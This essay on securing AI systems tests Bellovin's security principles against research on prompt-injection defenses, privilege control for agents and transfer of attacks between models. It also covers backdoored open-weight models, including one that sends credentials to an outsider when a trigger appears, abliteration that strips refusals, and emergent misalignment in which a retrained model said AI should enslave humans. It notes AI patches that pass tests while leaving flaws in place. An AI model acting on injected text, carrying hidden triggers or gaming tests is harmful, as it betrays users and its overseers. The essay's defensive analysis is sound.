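Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past even a combination of several guardrails. However, they gave their automated attacker plenty of computing power and, in the tests of detectors, let it see the detector's confidence score. A spammer would have neither advantage. The researchers accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks. In Bellovin's terms, such a filter may be good enough against joy hackers but useless against a determined specialist.

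Some newer models resist attacks better. *Heads of Security* (2026) used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to produce attackers for particular models. These attackers succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended model, and 54% and 87% of the time in two runs against one hardened with SecAlign. They succeeded 0% of the time against the paper's own defense, which also changes the model itself. That is encouraging, but most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested had also started out with attack success rates near zero.

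### Rules outside the model

If attackers can usually persuade a model to drop its defenses, developers can instead enforce the rule in ordinary software, which doesn't interpret the attacker's message. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches using an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attempts across nine setups to get a model to reveal secrets. Every defense that relied on the model eventually broke. Only a filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user received it, held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

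Keeping a secret is easy for this kind of filter, because what must not appear can be specified in advance. The email agent is harder to protect, because forwarding a contract may be theft or exactly what the employee asked for, and the message may be worded the same in both cases.

One solution is to decide what the agent may do before it reads anything untrusted. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests such a design on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with injections hidden in the material the agent reads. The design applies least privilege to each task. The system receives a policy on how the agent may behave and enforces it however persuasive the injected text is. When the researchers supplied a suitable policy for every task, no attack succeeded in banking, travel, Slack or general office work, even when the attackers adapted to the defense. The agents completed somewhat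 fewer tasks overall. Under adaptive attack, the drop was almost zero for Slack and largest for office work.

Someone still has to choose the policy. When the researchers left this to a language model, adaptive attackers succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios, though still in none of the other three areas. Part of the weakness has moved to the choice of policy, much as the thief in Bellovin's example goes after the key when the file is encrypted. The experiment used only diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps, so the figures may differ for the more common models that write one word after another.

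Other designs also depend on a second model. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), in the Progent system, a language model writes the policy from the user's request and updates it at each step, while ordinary code enforces it. In DRIFT, a language model plans the agent's actions and then checks whether each one follows the plan. Those models belong to the trusted computing base, so a designer can't treat the whole defense as simple code.

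*INFUSE* (2026) reports much less favorable results for privilege control. It tested Progent and a design based on CaMeL, which separates the plan for a task from the untrusted data the agent handles. The tests covered 200 combinations of attack and task for each model. Progent reduced the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. The CaMeL-style control reduced usefulness less but barely changed the success rate of attacks. Of the added defenses, only Meta SecAlign measurably improved security, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken that trained model a year earlier.

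*INFUSE* tested its own versions of the two controls and says the results may not hold for others. Even so, its results differ greatly from those of *Only What You've Signed up For*. A policy that fits the task can stop attacks with a moderate loss of usefulness, while a poorly fitting one may block the agent's work or let the attack through. Few businesses that weigh costs as Bellovin advises would pay for an email agent that had lost two-thirds of its usefulness.

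### Does it help to combine different models?

A company could also ask several different models to check an action and let it proceed only if they agree. This adds complexity, which Bellovin dislikes, but machine learning might be an exception. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), Nicolas Papernot, then a researcher at Google Brain, observed that running several operating system versions on one network generally harms security because it adds complexity, but argued that combining machine-learning models can improve it.

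Papernot's main example is PATE, a method for protecting the privacy of training data. Developers divide sensitive records into separate groups, train a model on each group, and have the models vote on an answer. Any one person's record affects only one model's vote, so it can have little influence on the result. Papernot suggested that models trained on independent data might also limit the harm from poisoning.

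The method works because the voting models are trained on different records. Three models checking the same email for injections lack that separation, since they all read the attacker's text. Papernot noted that different models tend to make many of the same errors, which is why an attack developed on one often works on another. He also kept simplicity as one of his principles for securing machine learning.

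Later research has found shared errors in language models too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would by chance. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

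Prompt injections that work on the most robust model in a group often work on the others too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyzed attacks from a public competition. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model there, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, worked on Opus. *It's a TRAP!* (2025) found a similar pattern in agents that browse the web, where injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average. If an attacker can beat the strongest model, adding a weaker one as a checker may therefore stop only a minority of the attacks.

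Using models from different developers helps more against some automated attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that pushes a particular model toward the attacker's goal. Strings made for a small Qwen model worked in about 25% to 36% of attempts against larger Qwen models but mostly failed against other developers' models. A second developer's model could therefore stop many such attacks, though a persuasive message in ordinary language has a better chance of fooling both models.

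## Can anyone assure that a complex AI system is safe?

Attacking a defense can reveal its weaknesses but can't prove that it is strong, so assurance requires a better reason for confidence. Bellovin doubted that anyone could supply one even for ordinary software. In his 2016 interview with Columbia University, he found it hard to imagine what a defense against buggy code would look like.

In *Bugs in our pockets*, Abelson and colleagues retell a story from the journalist Nicole Perlroth about how hard the checking is. Robert Morris, a co-author of the 1979 password paper, later became chief scientist of the National Security Agency's computer security center. He was certain that the agency could find any backdoor in a program of fewer than 10,000 lines. James Gosler of Sandia National Laboratories hid traps in a program of fewer than 3,000 lines, and Morris's elite team could not find them.

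One failed search, retold decades later, doesn't prove that other searchers would fail. But Morris's team had the advantage of searching a short program in a language they could read. A web browser has millions of lines of code, and a language model's learned behavior isn't in readable code.

### Why software has no strength rating

Builders can look up how long a wall will resist fire. A wooden wall with a certain insulation and plasterboard is rated for one hour, and a thicker version for two. Bellovin (2006), in *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics*, asked for a similar number for software under attack. He reluctantly concluded that nobody could produce one without a major change in technology.

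Bellovin starts by assuming that all software has bugs and, following Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will. Some bugs in a security program will therefore weaken security. Even careful auditors can miss one, and they can't measure how much effort a clever attacker would need to find it. Once an attacker finds it, the whole protection may fail at once, which is why Bellovin calls software brittle. One of his examples is the Witty worm of 2004, which spread through a flaw in firewall products and so infected computers whose owners had tried to protect them.

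Extra layers of defense add less safety than multiplying their miss rates suggests if an attacker can break them one at a time. A thief may need 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tries to open a lock with three ten-position dials if it gives no sign until all three are right. If each dial clicks at the right number, he needs at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Bellovin thinks layers of software are like the clicking dials, because a layer that an attacker has broken no longer hinders his work on the next. The attacker can also buy a copy of the system and practice at home.

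Adding layers can also create new security holes. In another of Bellovin's examples, researchers found a harmful interaction between Java programs and the part of a firewall that handled file transfers. He thought the solution might be either software that repairs itself after an attacker breaks through, or a method of combining layers that makes their strength grow faster than their number.

Bellovin's argument rests on rules of thumb, and he probably goes too far when he calls the strength of every layer "very, very low." Some flaws are hard to find. Abelson and colleagues note that makers of hacking tools for governments pay much more for flaws than software vendors do, and those prices roughly indicate the effort of finding them. But high prices for known flaws don't mean the next one will be hard to find, and somebody might find it in an afternoon. The prompt-injection defenses that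 seemed nearly perfect until attackers adapted support Bellovin on this point.

### When nobody wrote the rules

A programmer can check ordinary code against a specification. The specification in Bellovin's example of the 1,024-character line omitted what the program should do with longer lines, but somebody could have added that. Nobody can write a full specification of a good reply to every possible message, which is one reason developers train language models on examples. Even after judging thousands of replies, a tester has no complete definition of correct behavior to apply to the rest.

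Repairing a language model also differs from repairing ordinary software. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of AI-found vulnerabilities lists a flaw at line 733 of sha.c, a file in the encryption library wolfSSL. A programmer can open that file, correct the code and run the test again. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers called weights, and there is usually no single weight to correct. Its developer can retrain it, but this changes weights that also affect other behavior.

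Retraining a model on one task can unexpectedly change its behavior on others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. A developer who retrains a model to fix one fault therefore has to test much more than that fault.

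Someone can also hide a fault on purpose. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change its weights and publish the result. One popular change, called abliteration, removes a direction in the weights that makes the model refuse requests. In *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, Schneier (2026) quotes a team at the security company ProjectDiscovery that tested what else an altered model could contain. Using an open model, a public dataset and a rented graphics processor, they trained in a backdoor at almost no cost. They started with a model of 1.5 billion weights, then connected one of 7 billion to OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The larger model handled ordinary requests normally, but when the trigger appeared, it sent the project's credentials to an outsider.

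The trigger can be a rare phrase, a customer's name or a future date, so a tester has little chance of finding it by trial and error. If it is three words in order, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000<sup>3</sup>, or a trillion, possibilities, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Even a thorough test might not reveal the eventual harm, because the model contained only the web address of its harmful instructions, and whoever controlled that address could change them months later.

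Abelson and colleagues had warned about backdoors in image classifiers, but this model could also act on what it recognized. The demonstration doesn't show how common such models are. A company can reduce the risk by downloading models from the original developer, checking that nobody has altered the files, keeping credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking connections to unknown addresses. These precautions follow from Bellovin's principles, but they can't show that the original model has no backdoors.

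### AI as a bug hunter

Bellovin's remark about buggy code is ten years old, and AI has since become very good at finding bugs in ordinary programs. On the CyberGym benchmark, language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. By May 22, the organizations and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

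Anthropic also searches open-source programs, many of which depend on volunteer maintainers. Its dashboard gives these counts for November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible vulnerability | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
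| The maintainers released a patch, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The rows are not a strict sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went directly to maintainers without outside review. The firms confirmed 94% of what they examined, but maintainers have patched only about 12% of what Anthropic reported.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, a security company, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. It also questions the 94% figure, because the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Those reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more checking to maintainers, so they don't directly contradict the firms' results. But Anthropic's figure includes real bugs that maintainers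 may see no reason to fix.

The public counts also leave out some successes. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that they omit repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make privately to their own products. But outsiders can't check those repairs, and Schneier objected in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

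Anthropic says people can't verify and fix bugs as fast as its models find them. In May, maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious bug, and some asked the company to slow down. AI can write patches too, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two models seldom repaired a flaw completely without changing how the program worked. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit the flaw, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place.

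The researchers chose six difficult flaws, and models newer than ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are now available. Companies had also used an older Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to Anthropic's May update. They were mostly repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those patches were complete.

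### Does it help to find bugs faster than people fix them?

By November 13, 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count found 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI, although Anthropic accounts for only about 0.5% of the entries.

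Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed steady. At a steady share, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones. Other counts show a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that disclosures rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. The monthly pace in 2026 was about two-thirds higher. The organizations keep different lists, so their figures don't combine into a single rate.

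A bug that only a defender knows about does no immediate harm, but somebody else may find it. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's findings and believes other people found and fixed some of them in the meantime. Attackers with similar tools could also find bugs that haven't been fixed yet.

Once a flaw or its patch is public, attackers try to exploit the flaw before users install the patch. An AI agent found a vulnerability in software from BeyondTrust, and Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups by the seventh day. Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to study patches and work out how to attack computers that don't have them yet. A company that waited a few days to update, as Bellovin advises home users to do, might have given the first group time to break in.

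Faster discovery therefore helps most when an organization can repair its own code and deliver the update quickly, as Mozilla can. The owner of an old router whose manufacturer no longer issues updates may be worse off, because attackers learn where to look when a flaw is published.

Cisco's security researchers at Talos expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. If that happens, AI may be the defense that Bellovin couldn't imagine in 2016. But a fall in the number of newly found bugs could mean either that few remain or that the tools can't detect the rest. A lower count also wouldn't give software the strength rating he wanted.

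### What a proof can cover

Programmers can also prove that a program has no bugs of a certain kind. In formal verification, they write a precise statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program does this for every possible input. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) verified the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C. A proof like this rules out the memory overflow in Bellovin's example, no matter how long a line the attacker enters.

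The seL4 proof took years of expert work. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so labor is becoming less of an obstacle. People still have to decide what to prove and what to assume. For example, the original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, worked correctly.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. The proofs had relied on false assumptions, mostly about how verified code interacted with unverified code. Verification had shrunk the trusted computing base, but some of what remained was faulty.

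Researchers can prove properties of neural networks too. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) examined networks for an experimental system that keeps drones from colliding. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The researchers proved, for example, that a network would advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was near and approaching from the left.

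Larger networks usually come with weaker guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked with a classifier for ordinary photographs. For 49% of the test pictures, they could certify, with high statistical confidence, that the answer was right and that no change smaller than 0.5 would alter it. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. If an attacker changes them all equally, the limit for each is

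0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013

which is about a third of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The certificate does not cover an attacker who turns the picture sideways or puts a sticker on the object.

A limit on small changes is even less useful for an email agent, because an attacker can write a new message. To prove that the agent never obeys a stranger, its developers would need an exact definition of obeying that still lets the agent use the information in an email. They could more easily verify the ordinary software around the model, for instance by proving that this software never sends mail to an address outside an approved list. That proof would hold whatever the attacker wrote, but the agent could still send a false message to a colleague on the list.

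### Safety on the road and security against an attacker

Without a proof, developers can rely on experience. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. This is strong evidence of safety, meaning that the cars seldom cause harm in ordinary conditions. Security, by contrast, is the ability to prevent harm when someone deliberately creates the conditions for it.

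Suppose that one particular failure never occurred in those 270 million miles. A standard statistical rule divides three by the number of trials to get an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

3 / 270,000,000 = 1 in 90 million miles

The limit holds only if future miles resemble past ones. An attacker who discovers what causes the failure can recreate those conditions on the next street, where the failure may happen every time. More miles of ordinary driving would lower the calculated limit without making the attack any harder.

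In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) did something similar to a research classifier for road signs. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the classifier misread it in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. Cars in ordinary traffic would almost never encounter that arrangement of stickers. The experiment didn't involve Waymo's cars, which use several kinds of sensor, so it shows only why their crash record isn't enough to answer the question.

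Averages can hide failures even when nobody is attacking. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

A model that always missed the same 3% of questions would score 97% whether it had to answer each question correctly once or five times in a row. A model with a 3% chance of missing any question on each try would also score 97% the first time, but it would get only 0.97<sup>5</sup>, or 86%, right five times in a row. The fall in the real scores means that the models sometimes fail on questions they can usually answer. Under attack, performance could fall below even 86%, because an attacker can keep rewording a question until the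 model gets it wrong.
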